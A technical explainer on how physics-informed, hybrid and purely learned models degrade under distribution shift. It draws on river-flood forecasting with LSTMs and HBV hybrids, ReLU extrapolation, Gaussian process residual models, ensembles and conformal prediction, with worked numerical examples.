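# Graceful degradation in physics-informed models under distribution shift

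## What graceful degradation means for a predictive model

Physics-informed machine learning combines physical laws with models that learn from data. The laws may be equations of motion, conservation of mass or energy, or limits on the values a quantity can take. One benefit its advocates expect is graceful degradation. When a model has to predict in conditions its data never covered, a model that contains physics should fail less severely than a purely learned model, which has no physical laws built in.

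In river forecasting, for example, hydrologists predict how much water a river will carry from the rain that falls on its catchment, the land that drains into it. Their standard purely learned tool is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network for time series that updates a set of internal numbers with each day's weather. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs on ten years of records from 196 Swiss catchments. They also trained a hybrid of learned and physical parts, in which an LSTM only sets the parameters of HBV, a simple river-flow model that moves water between storage buckets and conserves mass. They then replaced the rain on 201 very wet dates with storms of a size expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years, according to Swiss rainfall statistics.

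For the three one-day storms that produced the most runoff, rainfall grew by 39% on average between the 50-year and the 300-year version. The LSTM's predicted flow grew by 6% and the hybrid's by 51%. The LSTM's grew so little because its structure and fitted weights rule out any prediction above 73 millimetres a day (hydrologists express flow as a depth of water over the whole catchment), although the largest flood in its training record reached 183. In practice, its predictions never passed 60, even under 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days.

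The storms were synthetic, so there is no measured flood to confirm the hybrid's prediction, and Baste and colleagues could judge only which answer was more plausible. Hydrologists expect soaked ground to shed a growing share of each extra millimetre of rain. That counts heavily against a prediction that flattens out, and slightly against the hybrid, whose response was close to a straight line. In ordinary conditions, the purely learned model was better, with a median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE) of 0.84 against the hybrid's 0.79. NSE is one minus the ratio of a model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the river's mean flow, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean.

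### Shift and extrapolation

A learned model is a function with adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs match the recorded outcomes in a set of examples called the training data. Developers usually hold back some examples from training and report the model's average accuracy on those. Because the held-back examples resemble the training data, this accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model will perform on examples unlike them.

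Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions in which the model is used. The examples come from a joint distribution p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where x is the inputs and y is the outcome, and either factor can change. If only p(x) changes, the inputs differ but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a larger storm hits the same valley. A change in p(y | x) means that the same inputs can lead to a different outcome, as when a storm produces a different flood after a wildfire or behind a new dam.

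Conservation of mass holds for large storms as well as small ones, so it can help a model make predictions for heavier rainfall than any gauge has recorded. It also holds after a dam is built, but the equations then help only if they include a term for the dam. Without that term, the model routes water as if the dam were not there, and checking its water budget does not reveal the error because the budget still balances.

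In practice, new inputs and changed relations are hard to tell apart. Baste and colleagues point out that extreme floods often coincide with a switch from flow below the ground to flow over it. An analyst with only rain and discharge data might call that a changed relation, but with enough information about the soil it would look like the same relation in a range with few observations.

Extrapolation is prediction for inputs or outcomes beyond the range that the training data cover. That range is obvious for a single input, but with twenty inputs, each may lie within its own recorded range while the combination is new, such as heavy warm rain on deep snow. Baste and colleagues concede that the term is hard to define in many dimensions, but their storms count as extrapolation because the rainfall alone lies at or beyond the edge of the record. They changed the rainfall but not the temperature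 or sunshine, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a huge storm from that of an unnatural combination of inputs. Extrapolation can also be defined by outcomes. In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025) trained only on years without a flood above the five-year level and tested on years with one.

However one draws the boundary, the data cannot in general determine what a model should predict far beyond it. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) conclude in *TrustMix* that every prediction that far out rests on an assumption. In most neural networks the assumption is implicit in the architecture, as the Swiss ceiling was. Gaussian process regression makes it explicit. It starts from a prior mean, moves towards the data where there are any, and returns to the prior mean, with growing uncertainty, where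 there are none. A model's fallback is the prediction it returns to when the training data carry no information about the case at hand.

### From broken parts to unfamiliar data

The phrase "graceful degradation" comes from fault-tolerant computing. *Performance-Related Reliability Measures for Computing Systems* (Beaudry, 1978) applied it to machines, such as multiprocessors, that can respond to a detected failure by reconfiguring to a lower level of performance. If one of four processors fails, the work continues more slowly. Because such a machine is only partly working, *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems* (Meyer, 1980) proposed "performability", a single measure that combines performance and reliability.

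In *Specifying graceful degradation*, Herlihy and Wing (1991) applied the idea to programs by ordering specifications from strict to lax. A program meets the preferred specification while its environment allows. When a site crashes or a network splits, the program may also do things its designers do not want but have agreed to tolerate. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (2002) aimed to measure how well a whole system degrades when several components fail in combination. Neural network researchers had adopted the term in the 1980s for networks whose recall worsened gradually as the cue became less complete or less accurate.

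*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021), a survey focused mainly on image recognition, applies the term to distribution shift. It cites Herlihy and Wing for the engineering sense, and defines the machine-learning sense as optimising a model's drop in performance as the data move further from the training distribution. The analogy is loose in one important respect, because Beaudry's multiprocessor detects a failure and then reconfigures, whereas a model that receives strange data has no failed part and may trigger no alarm. Dymond is therefore concerned with the confidence that often accompanies a model's errors more than with the errors themselves. In the one game that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, lost to a champion, it rated its chance of winning very high until a pivotal move turned the game.

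A predictive model degrades gracefully if its accuracy falls gradually and by a limited amount as conditions move away from the training data, and if its reported uncertainty reflects that loss. All three requirements are needed, because a model can lose little accuracy on average but fail abruptly past some threshold, and its accuracy can decline smoothly while its error bars do not widen.

Dymond sorts the remedies into passive and active approaches. In a passive approach, the finished model produces a suitable output without further information. In an active one, somebody updates or retrains the model once it encounters data on which it is uncertain. One of the survey's examples is a drone that surveys a coast after a tsunami. A passive image model could flag a scene as unfamiliar and recommend that a person catalogue it, or it could report flooded land without naming the kind of land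 underneath. An active version would learn from an operator's labels for the unfamiliar scenes. Building physics into the model from the start is a passive approach. For a once-in-300-years flood, passive approaches are almost the only option, because nobody can collect examples beforehand.

TrustMix, a recent passive method, uses the term more narrowly to mean that predictions converge on a user-chosen fallback as a measure of distance from the training data grows. It mixes a trained network's output with the fallback, and the weight on the network can only shrink with distance. The fallback may encode domain knowledge. If there is none, the default for numerical predictions is the mean and spread of the network's predictions over the training data. Ziomek and colleagues prove the convergence but do not guarantee that the fallback predicts well. A river model that reverted to its average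 flow during an extreme flood would degrade gracefully in this sense, but its forecast would be useless.

### Four measures that can disagree

Whether a model counts as degrading gracefully therefore depends on what one measures. The simplest measure is the error under shift, which is the average error on cases outside the training conditions. Anyone acting on a forecast will care about this number first.

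The drop from ordinary accuracy compares a model's error under shift with its error in familiar conditions, as a difference or a ratio. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), a benchmark of large networks that simulate physical systems, uses the ratio and calls it ShiftDamage. A value near 1 means the shifted cases are no harder for the model than the familiar ones, and a value above 1 indicates lost robustness. The benchmark separately varies each system's dynamic scale and the complexity of its starting state. The damage depended on both the direction of the change and the equation behind the system, so a single number can hide much of this variation.

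The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. The figures below are invented, with errors in percent of the true value.

| Model | Ordinary error | Error under shift | Rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, purely learned | 5 | 15 | 10 | 3.0 |
| B, hybrid | 12 | 18 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C, crude rule of thumb | 40 | 44 | 4 | 1.1 |

Model A has the lowest error under shift but the largest drop in accuracy. Model B's drop is smaller, partly because it was less accurate to begin with. Model C degrades least but is too inaccurate to use. A small drop is good only if the model was reasonably accurate before the shift, so the drop should be reported alongside the ordinary error. The absolute increase in error and the ratio of shifted to ordinary error can also rank models differently. An error that goes from 1 to 3 rises by less than Model B's, yet it triples.

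Averages also hide single absurd predictions, so a further measure is whether the error stays bounded and the prediction stays physically possible, with no negative flows and no water created from nothing. A bounded output does not guarantee a bounded error. The Swiss LSTM cannot predict more than 73 millimetres a day, so its error has no limit, because every millimetre of flood above that ceiling adds at least a millimetre of error. A physically possible prediction can also be inaccurate. HBV conserves mass in any storm but can still flatten the peak of a flash flood by passing the water through a series of slow buckets.

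Real tests produce such disagreements too. When Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared an LSTM, a hybrid and plain HBV on 531 river basins in the United States, errors on the rarest floods were close to 60% for all three. The gap between the LSTM and the hybrid was smaller than the variation between training runs with different random starts. The models therefore tied on error under shift, and all three did poorly. But only the LSTM had a ceiling on the flow it could predict, and several of the floods it missed worst were above that ceiling.

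The remaining measure is whether the stated uncertainty grows with the error. *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026), the opening article of a series on statistical standards for machine learning in physics, argues that a narrow uncertainty band is useful only if someone can show that it is calibrated. A calibrated 90% band contains the true value nine times in ten. Dymond separates two sources of uncertainty that such a band has to cover. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as noise in river gauge readings. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data and is the part that should grow under shift.

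*NeuroForge* (2026) tests a warning signal of this kind in networks that predict the airflow around wing sections. The signal is the residual, the amount by which a predicted flow violates the equations of fluid motion. When the angle between wing and airstream was outside the training range, the correlation between residual and actual error was 0.31 for a plain network and 0.75 for a network with an added correction step, averaged over three training runs. When the shift was in the Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of a flow with its viscosity, the correlation remained about 0.75 for both networks. A physical check can therefore still track error outside the training range, but this may depend on the model and the kind of shift. Correlation helps identify suspect predictions, but without calibration the residual does not give the size of their errors.

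For an engineer, a forecast's uncertainty estimate can matter more than its error. A mediocre forecast with suitably wide uncertainty bands lets the engineer set an adequate safety margin, while a somewhat more accurate forecast with bands that are too narrow may not. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* that a model needs validation and quantified uncertainty, as well as predictive performance, to qualify for engineering use.

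### Ways of building in physics

A physical prior is physical knowledge that a model contains before training. It can enter the model in several ways, and *What Is Physics-Informed Machine Learning?*, Markowski's overview for the software company MathWorks, illustrates most of them with a pendulum. Without friction, the pendulum's angle θ obeys θ″ = −ω₀² sin θ, where θ″ is the angular acceleration and ω₀ sets the pace of the swing.

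One way to combine an equation with a network is to train the network to predict the equation's error, then add that correction to the equation's prediction. This is a residual model. If the correction shrinks toward zero far from the training data, the model falls back on the equation there. Another way is to embed the equation in the model and use a network only for the part that is unknown, such as a friction term in the pendulum's acceleration or the parameters of HBV in the Swiss hybrid. Both are hybrid models, which engineers also call grey-box models.

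A hard constraint is a physical rule that the model's structure makes impossible to break. If a pendulum cannot swing past some angle, a final layer can keep every output within the permitted range. Markowski's example does this with the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off at −1 and 1. The same function bounds the internal state of an LSTM and so contributes to the ceiling on its predictions. Unlike the pendulum's limit, the LSTM's ceiling of 73 millimetres has no physical basis in the Swiss rivers it models.

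A soft constraint penalises violations only during training. The best-known example is the physics-informed neural network (PINN), which is trained to minimise its mismatch with the data plus a penalty for violating a differential equation. Nothing enforces the equation after training, so the network's predictions may violate it.

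## What a purely learned model predicts outside its training data

A purely learned model returns a prediction for any input, and outside its training data that prediction depends on the assumptions built into its architecture.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares several kinds of model trained to predict the heating load of simulated buildings. In the training data, the glazing ratio, a measure of window area, was at most 25%. The models then predicted the load at 40%, where the correct average was 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. A forest of decision trees predicted 22.8, the value it had learned at 25%, because a tree gives the same answer for every input beyond its last split point. A group of neural networks continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. A Gaussian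 process reverted towards its prior mean and predicted 21.9.

The networks came closest because the load happened to keep rising. If it had levelled off after 25%, the forest would have come closest, even with the same training data. Across the seven engineering datasets that Lawal and colleagues tested, no method scored best on more than two.

### Straight lines

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, meaning their sums are positive, the network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the pattern eventually stops changing along any straight path away from the origin, and the prediction then changes at a constant rate.

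This could in principle happen very far out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that it happens almost as soon as the inputs leave the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions there, the fit explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. They also proved a version of the result for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained on squared error in very small steps. For a direction v and a step h,

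f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β_v · h as t grows,

and the slope approaches β_v at a rate of 1/t. The training data influence the slope, but the straight line comes from the ReLUs.

Suppose a network has learned y = x² perfectly up to x = 10 and then continues along the tangent, which has a slope of 20. It predicts 300 at x = 20, where the true value is 400, and 500 at x = 30, where the true value is 900. Drag on a vehicle grows with the square of its speed, so a ReLU network trained at low speeds could make this kind of error.

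Xu and colleagues proved that the network recovers a linear function if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant during training, or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors outside the data were much larger. Extrapolation also depends on the type of unit in the network. A two-layer network of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic function well, but a four-layer one did not, because stacked squares produce higher powers. A network extrapolates well when the shape imposed by its architecture resembles the true function, and a developer needs knowledge from outside the training data to choose that architecture.

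The form of the inputs also affects extrapolation. When one end of a rod is suddenly heated, the warmth reaches a depth proportional to the square root of time, but a standard network receives plain time as its input. In *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework*, Yadav, Dubey and colleagues (2026) trained an LSTM variant and a PINN on a middle stretch of this process. Both models were accurate within that stretch but much worse at earlier times, even though the PINN's training penalty included the heat equation. The researchers attribute part of the failure to the mismatch between plain time and its square root. Another part comes from the task itself, because running heat flow backwards means recovering sharp detail that diffusion has smoothed away.

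Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a layer to a standard size, can also stop a network's output from growing without limit. Ziomek and Whittle (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such step keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded however far the input lies from the data. Without one, a broad class of networks can produce extremely large outputs.

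### Growing confidence in a classifier

Extrapolating in straight lines has a stranger effect in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the higher-scoring class is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

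In a ReLU classifier, the class scores eventually change linearly as the input is scaled up, so the gaps between them keep growing. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the network's confidence in some class approaches 1 for almost any input direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the outer region. A classifier that labels a machine healthy or faulty from its vibrations could therefore become more confident as the vibrations grow beyond the range in its training data. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not prevent this, because the gaps still grow without limit.

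Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance between an input and stored examples. Far from all examples, every unit's output approaches zero and the predicted class probabilities become equal. Their ReLU theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Physical measurements are also bounded. The theorem shows which way confidence eventually moves, but not how high it is for a given unfamiliar input.

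### Drifting back to a constant

Images and text often produce the opposite pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as blurred photographs and sketches in place of photographs. The easier it was to tell the shifted inputs from the training inputs, the closer the predictions came to one constant. That constant was often near the best guess a model could make without seeing the input at all:

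c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ),

where L is the training loss and the yᵢ are the N training outcomes. For squared error, c* is the average outcome. For a classifier trained in the usual way, it is the share of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the weights. After training, a layer responds strongly to a small set of patterns common in its data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In their tests, the biases added up to roughly c*.

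The drift is compatible with the straight-line result because the two involve different changes to the input. The straight-line result applies along a ray, where an input grows in size but keeps its pattern, as when the same storm brings twice the rain. Blurring a photograph changes its pattern, while its pixel values stay within a limited range. Engineering and river models often face inputs that grow in size, so evidence from images is a weak guide to how they will behave.

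The drift also has exceptions. Kang and colleagues tested a network that estimated age from faces. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the pictures were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages, away from the constant. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

Developers can use this drift where it occurs. In one experiment with ten classes, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 4 and abstaining scored 0. As images became noisier, the predictions of a network trained on these rewards drifted toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often.

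A Gaussian process is designed to return to a constant prediction far from its training data. Its prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values, which measure how similar the new input is to each training input and usually shrink with distance. Take a process with a prior mean of zero, a single exact observation of 10, and the kernel e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance from that observation. The prediction is 10e^(−d²/2), which is 6.1 at distance 1, 1.4 at distance 2 and 0.1 at distance 3. At those distances, the variance rises to 63%, 98% and almost 100% of its prior value. Modellers usually subtract the training average first, so "zero" normally means that average. A physical equation can replace the constant as the prior mean.

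### Why an LSTM has a ceiling

The Swiss LSTM's limit of 73 millimetres a day follows from its last two steps, as Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, show. An LSTM stores its memory in numbers called cell states. Each day it turns every cell state cᵢ into a hidden state

hᵢ = oᵢ × tanh(cᵢ).

The factor oᵢ, called the output gate, lies between 0 and 1, and the hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1. Every hidden state therefore lies between −1 and 1. The final layer adds the hidden states up, using weights wᵢ and a bias b that are fixed after training:

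predicted flow = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ.

Each hidden state hᵢ stays between −1 and 1, so no product wᵢhᵢ can exceed |wᵢ|, and the prediction cannot exceed b + |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|. This limit holds however much rain falls, because rainfall affects the prediction only through the hidden states.

An invented network has three hidden states, weights of 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5, and a bias of 0.3. Its prediction approaches a maximum of 0.3 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 4.3 as the hidden states approach 1, −1 and 1. Developers usually train on standardised flows, so they have to convert this number back to millimetres a day. If the training flows have a mean of 2 millimetres a day and a standard deviation of 4, the ceiling is 2 + 4.3 × 4 = 19.2 millimetres a day. By the same reasoning, the floor is 2 − 3.7 × 4 = −12.8 millimetres a day, which is impossible because a river's flow can't be negative.

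Actual predictions stay below the ceiling because a storm rarely pushes every hidden state to its extreme. With hidden states of 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5, the invented network predicts 14.2 millimetres. In the one-day Swiss storms, Baste and colleagues found that at most about three quarters of the cell states were close to saturation. The input gate, which controls how much new information enters the memory, blocked much of the information about the extreme rain.

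Larger and more varied training data raise the maximum flow the model can predict, since the final layer needs larger weights to fit higher flows, but they cannot remove the limit. Units with unbounded outputs could remove it, but Baste and colleagues warn that the cell states might then grow uncontrollably and destabilise training. They similarly attribute the hybrid's nearly linear response to buckets that release water in proportion to their contents and to saturation, in extreme rain, of the LSTM that sets the hybrid's parameters.

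### Errors with and without stated confidence

The Swiss LSTM predicts one number a day, with no interval or probability attached, so when it falls far short of a flood, the error is large but can't be measured as overconfidence. Kang and colleagues note that a network trained on squared error gives no estimate of uncertainty. A confident error requires a stated range that excludes the truth, such as "between 55 and 65, with 95% probability" for a flood of 100. A single number can still mislead a reader who takes it to be reliable, and the remedy is to add an uncertainty estimate. Correcting an estimate that is too narrow is harder, because the data lack the cases that would show the right width.

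Lawal and colleagues tested twelve methods that state their uncertainty as 95% intervals. They measured coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the intervals. On data like the training data, most methods came near 95%. Under the most severe shifts, which included hotter weather and faster ships than any in training, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always give an interval. The three methods with the smallest errors under shift covered only 40% to 55% of the true values, because their intervals did not widen as their errors grew.

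#### Ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starts. Its users treat disagreement among the members as a sign of uncertainty. One can write the prediction of member j as

truth + shared bias + individual deviation of member j.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions measures only how its members differ from one another, because a shared bias shifts them all together. Five LSTMs with ceilings between 70 and 76 millimetres could give predictions for a flood of 183 millimetres that are close together but all far too low.

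In a synthetic example in *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, regularisation (the pressure towards simpler functions during training) gave all members of an ensemble the same bias. The ensemble understated its epistemic uncertainty and attributed part of the bias to noise, although the data contained almost no noise. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) had warned against treating disagreement between members as a clean measure of epistemic uncertainty. It found that disagreement did not rise on unfamiliar data independently of the uncertainty that individual members already predicted.

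Recent results on ensembles from scientific and engineering problems are mixed. *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) supports them. Its networks trained on data from a quantum system driven at one strength, and their uncertainty estimates almost always rose as the strength moved away from that value. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), which studies networks for data such as social graphs, an ensemble added little to a single model's uncertainty estimate, with or without a distribution shift.

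Uncertainty can also rise too little. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues, the ensemble's intervals tended to be wider where its errors were larger (median rank correlation 0.65), but they covered only 60% of the true values. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model that predicts a robot's movements. A hundred steps ahead, its 68% intervals contained only 15% of the outcomes, even though the ensemble members had been trained independently.

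#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, a developer sets aside some calibration cases, say 99, and records the model's absolute error on each. If the 95th smallest error is 3, every new prediction gets an interval of plus or minus 3. When a new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks. The interval then has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value, however poor the model.

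This argument fails for an unprecedented storm, because the model's error is likely to rank near the top. The interval remains plus or minus 3 even if the model misses by 100. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that exchangeability is hard to verify and that real data often violate it. For the buildings with 40% glazing, the conformal methods that Lawal and colleagues built on decision trees covered 3% and 4% of the true values. Calibration had widened the intervals by an amount suited to familiar buildings, but the predictions inside those intervals had stopped rising.

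One conformal variant gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new case, and returns no interval when too few do. On the five datasets that required extrapolation, it returned none 98% of the time. This warns the engineer that few calibration cases are relevant, but provides no forecast. The few intervals it did return were not always reliable. For concrete older than any in the training data, it returned an interval 3% of the time, and those intervals contained the true value in 67% of cases.

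#### Wide intervals and familiar inputs

A Gaussian process widens its intervals away from the data, by an amount that depends on its kernel. With one kernel, Lawal and colleagues' process covered every case at ship speeds above the training range, but its intervals were twice as wide as the target's whole range. Tuning on familiar data selected a different type of kernel, and coverage fell to 80%. On the buildings, the same change of kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Performance on familiar data did not indicate which kernel would work better outside it.

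The widening also depends on the inputs being far from the training data. In another test, Lawal and colleagues trained models on readings from before December 2004 to correct a low-cost air-quality sensor, then used them through the winter. The season and the sensor's ageing changed the relation between its signal and the true carbon monoxide level, but almost all the individual inputs stayed within their earlier ranges. From December to March, the Gaussian process's 95% intervals covered only 69% to 74% of the true values each month. The winter readings were close to the training data by the model's measure of distance, so it did not return to its prior mean or prior uncertainty.

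Lawal and colleagues conclude that no method that learns only from the original data can guarantee its coverage when it extrapolates. An engineer who needs such a guarantee has to add physical knowledge, take measurements in the new conditions, or set the model to return no prediction.

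## How correcting a physical model makes it the fallback

In the early 1990s, chemical engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed residual models, which add a learned correction to a physical model's prediction. In *Embedding Theoretical Models in Neural Networks*, Kramer, Thompson and Bhagat (1992) ran a default model in parallel with a radial basis function network and reported more control over extrapolation than earlier networks allowed.

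*Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks* (Thompson and Kramer, 1994) attributes that control to a simple physical model, which determines how the hybrid extrapolates where training data are lacking. Where there are data, the network corrects the physical model's errors. Thompson and Kramer used the hybrid to predict cell mass and the amount of product in a penicillin fermentation, and required the predictions to satisfy mass balances. They report that it needed less data than a network alone and extrapolated more reliably. One fermentation process is weak evidence for a general claim on its own, but the mechanism also follows from the arithmetic of the correction.

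### Corrections that fade with distance

In its simplest form, the hybrid's prediction for an input x is

m(x) + w₁φ(|x − c₁|) + … + wₙφ(|x − cₙ|).

Here m(x) is the physical model's prediction, the c's are points at or near the training inputs, and the w's are weights learned in training. A common choice for φ is e^(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance from x to one of these points and ℓ, the length scale, controls how far each point's influence reaches. This function equals 1 at the point and about 0.0003 four length scales away.

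The weights stay fixed after training, and each one is multiplied by a number close to zero when the input is far from all the points. Only m(x) then remains. The hybrid needs no test for unfamiliar inputs and no rule for switching between models.

Some standard radial functions grow with distance instead of fading. A correction made from those would not return the prediction to the physical model.

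### The Gaussian process version

A Gaussian process does the same thing and also gives an uncertainty. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, describe the procedure in the chapter *Regression*: subtract the physical model's predictions from the observations, fit an ordinary zero-mean process to the differences, and add the physical model back. The prediction is

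m(x) + k(x, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹(y − m(X)),

and its variance is

k(x, x) − k(x, X)[K + σ²I]⁻¹k(X, x).

X contains the training inputs and y their observed outcomes, so y − m(X) gives the physical model's errors on the training data. K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix converts the errors into weights, accounting for noise and for nearby observations that partly repeat one another. The row k(x, X) holds the kernel values between the new input and each training input. The correction is therefore a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training inputs, the same form as a radial basis function network.

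With a local kernel, k(x, X) goes to zero as x moves away from the data, so the correction vanishes and the prediction becomes m(x). The subtracted term in the variance also vanishes, leaving the prior variance k(x, x). Because that term is never negative, the variance never exceeds its prior value.

The technique predates its use with neural networks. Rasmussen and Williams note that Blight and Ott used a Gaussian process in 1975 to model the residuals of a polynomial regression. *Grey-box Models for wave loading prediction* (Pitchforth, Rogers and colleagues, 2021) relies on the same return to the prior when correcting a standard formula for the force of waves on an offshore tower.

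Many applications still leave the prior mean at zero. *On Integrating Prior Knowledge into Gaussian Processes for Prognostic Health Monitoring* (Pfingstl and Zimmermann, 2022) lists thirteen studies that predict or assess wear, cracks and other damage, eight of which used only a zero mean. With a local kernel and no other adjustment, a model with a zero mean eventually predicts that a growing crack will close up again.

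### A worked example

Suppose the physical law is m(x) = 10x and the only observation, which is noise-free, is 12 at x = 1, so the law is 2 too low there. If the residual has a length scale of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 2, the correction at a distance d from the observation is 2e^(−d²/2) and the variance is 4(1 − e^(−d²)). At x = 2, the correction is 2 × 0.607 = 1.21, and the prediction is 20 + 1.21 = 21.21.

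The table compares this hybrid with a zero-mean process that has the same length scale, and with two possible truths.

| x | Hybrid | Hybrid's standard deviation | Zero-mean process | Truth if 10x + 2 | Truth if 10x + 2x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.00 | 0 | 12.00 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 21.21 | 1.59 | 7.28 | 22 | 28 |
| 3 | 30.27 | 1.98 | 1.62 | 32 | 48 |
| 4 | 40.02 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 42 | 72 |

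If the true function is 10x + 2, the hybrid degrades gracefully. Its error rises smoothly from 0 to about 2 and stays there. At x = 4, its 95% interval, from 36.1 to 43.9, contains the true value of 42, while the zero-mean process's prediction is off by almost 42.

If the truth is 10x + 2x², the hybrid's prediction at x = 4 is off by 32, or sixteen of its own standard deviations. The hybrid is overconfident because its standard deviation cannot exceed 2. Both truths equal 12 at x = 1, so the observation cannot be used to tell which is correct.

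A zero-mean process is an easy baseline to beat here. If the modeller first subtracts the average of the data, which is 12, the process predicts 12 everywhere. At x = 4 it misses by 30 or 60, depending on which truth holds, and the physical fallback still does better in both cases. But if the quantity levels off at 12, as a motor's output might once it reaches its limit, the constant is exactly right and the hybrid misses by 28, so the physical fallback is better only where the law is closer to the truth than the constant is.

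Rasmussen and Williams point out that the variance formula contains no observed outcomes. If the observation at x = 1 had been 30 instead of 12, the law would have been wrong by ten prior standard deviations, yet the hybrid's standard deviation at x = 4 would still be 2. Re-estimating the prior variance from the data would widen the interval, but the estimate would reflect the law's errors near the data, not those farther out.

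The model therefore degrades gracefully as long as the physical law holds beyond the range of the data, the correction fades there, and the prior variance covers the law's likely error.

### How far the law holds

Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model*, part of a course for nuclear physicists, describes a law that holds at first and then fails. A one-kilogram ball falls from a 60-metre tower, slowed by a drag force of 0.4 times the square of its speed. The physical model leaves out drag, so its predicted speed is 9.8 metres per second after one second and keeps rising. With drag, the speed is about 4.8 metres per second after one second and never exceeds 4.95.

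After a tenth of a second, the free-fall speed and the true speed differ by only about 1%. The free-fall law would fit measurements from that period almost perfectly, and a residual model trained on them would fall back on free fall. Three seconds into the drop, it would predict about 29 metres per second, roughly six times the true speed.

A law can also fit poorly within the range of the training data. Rasmussen and Williams report a test in which models predicted the torque at a robot arm's joint from the arm's position and motion. The equations for rigid bodies had a squared error of 10.4% of the torque's variance, against 7.5% for a linear regression and 1.1% for a Gaussian process. The arm was light, flexible and driven by hydraulics, so it did not behave like a set of rigid bodies. However, the test cases resembled the training data, so these figures do not show which model would be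 the best fallback for movements unlike any in training.

### When the correction does not fade

Many residual models use a neural network for the correction instead of a Gaussian process. A ReLU network continues in a straight line outside its training data, so the correction grows and the hybrid no longer falls back to the law. If the correction has slope s at the edge of the data, a hybrid built on the law 10x eventually rises by 10 + s per unit of x.

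Suppose the truth is 10x + 2, the physical law gives 10x, and noise in the training data gives the correction a slope of −2. The correction is 2 at x = 1, −4 at x = 4 and −18 at x = 11. At x = 11, the hybrid therefore predicts 92, while the uncorrected law predicts 110 and the truth is 112. If the correction's slope were −10, it would cancel the law's slope and the hybrid would predict a constant.

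Other architectures fall between these cases. A forest of decision trees adds the same correction to every input beyond its last split. An LSTM's correction is bounded, so it cannot dominate a law whose predictions keep growing, but it doesn't necessarily go to zero.

Fading has a drawback too, because it discards information about how the law fails. In the earlier example, where the truth is 10x + 2x², a second observation of 5.5 at x = 0.5 would show that the law's error grows with x, from 0.5 there to 2 at x = 1. The Gaussian process's correction continues this trend briefly, rising to 2.75 at x = 1.5, but then falls to 0.70 at x = 3 and 0.07 at x = 4, where the true error is 32. A ReLU correction that continued along the tangent at x = 1, with a slope of 4, would reach 14 at x = 4. The hybrid would then predict 54, which is closer to the true 72 than the 40 predicted with the Gaussian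 process.

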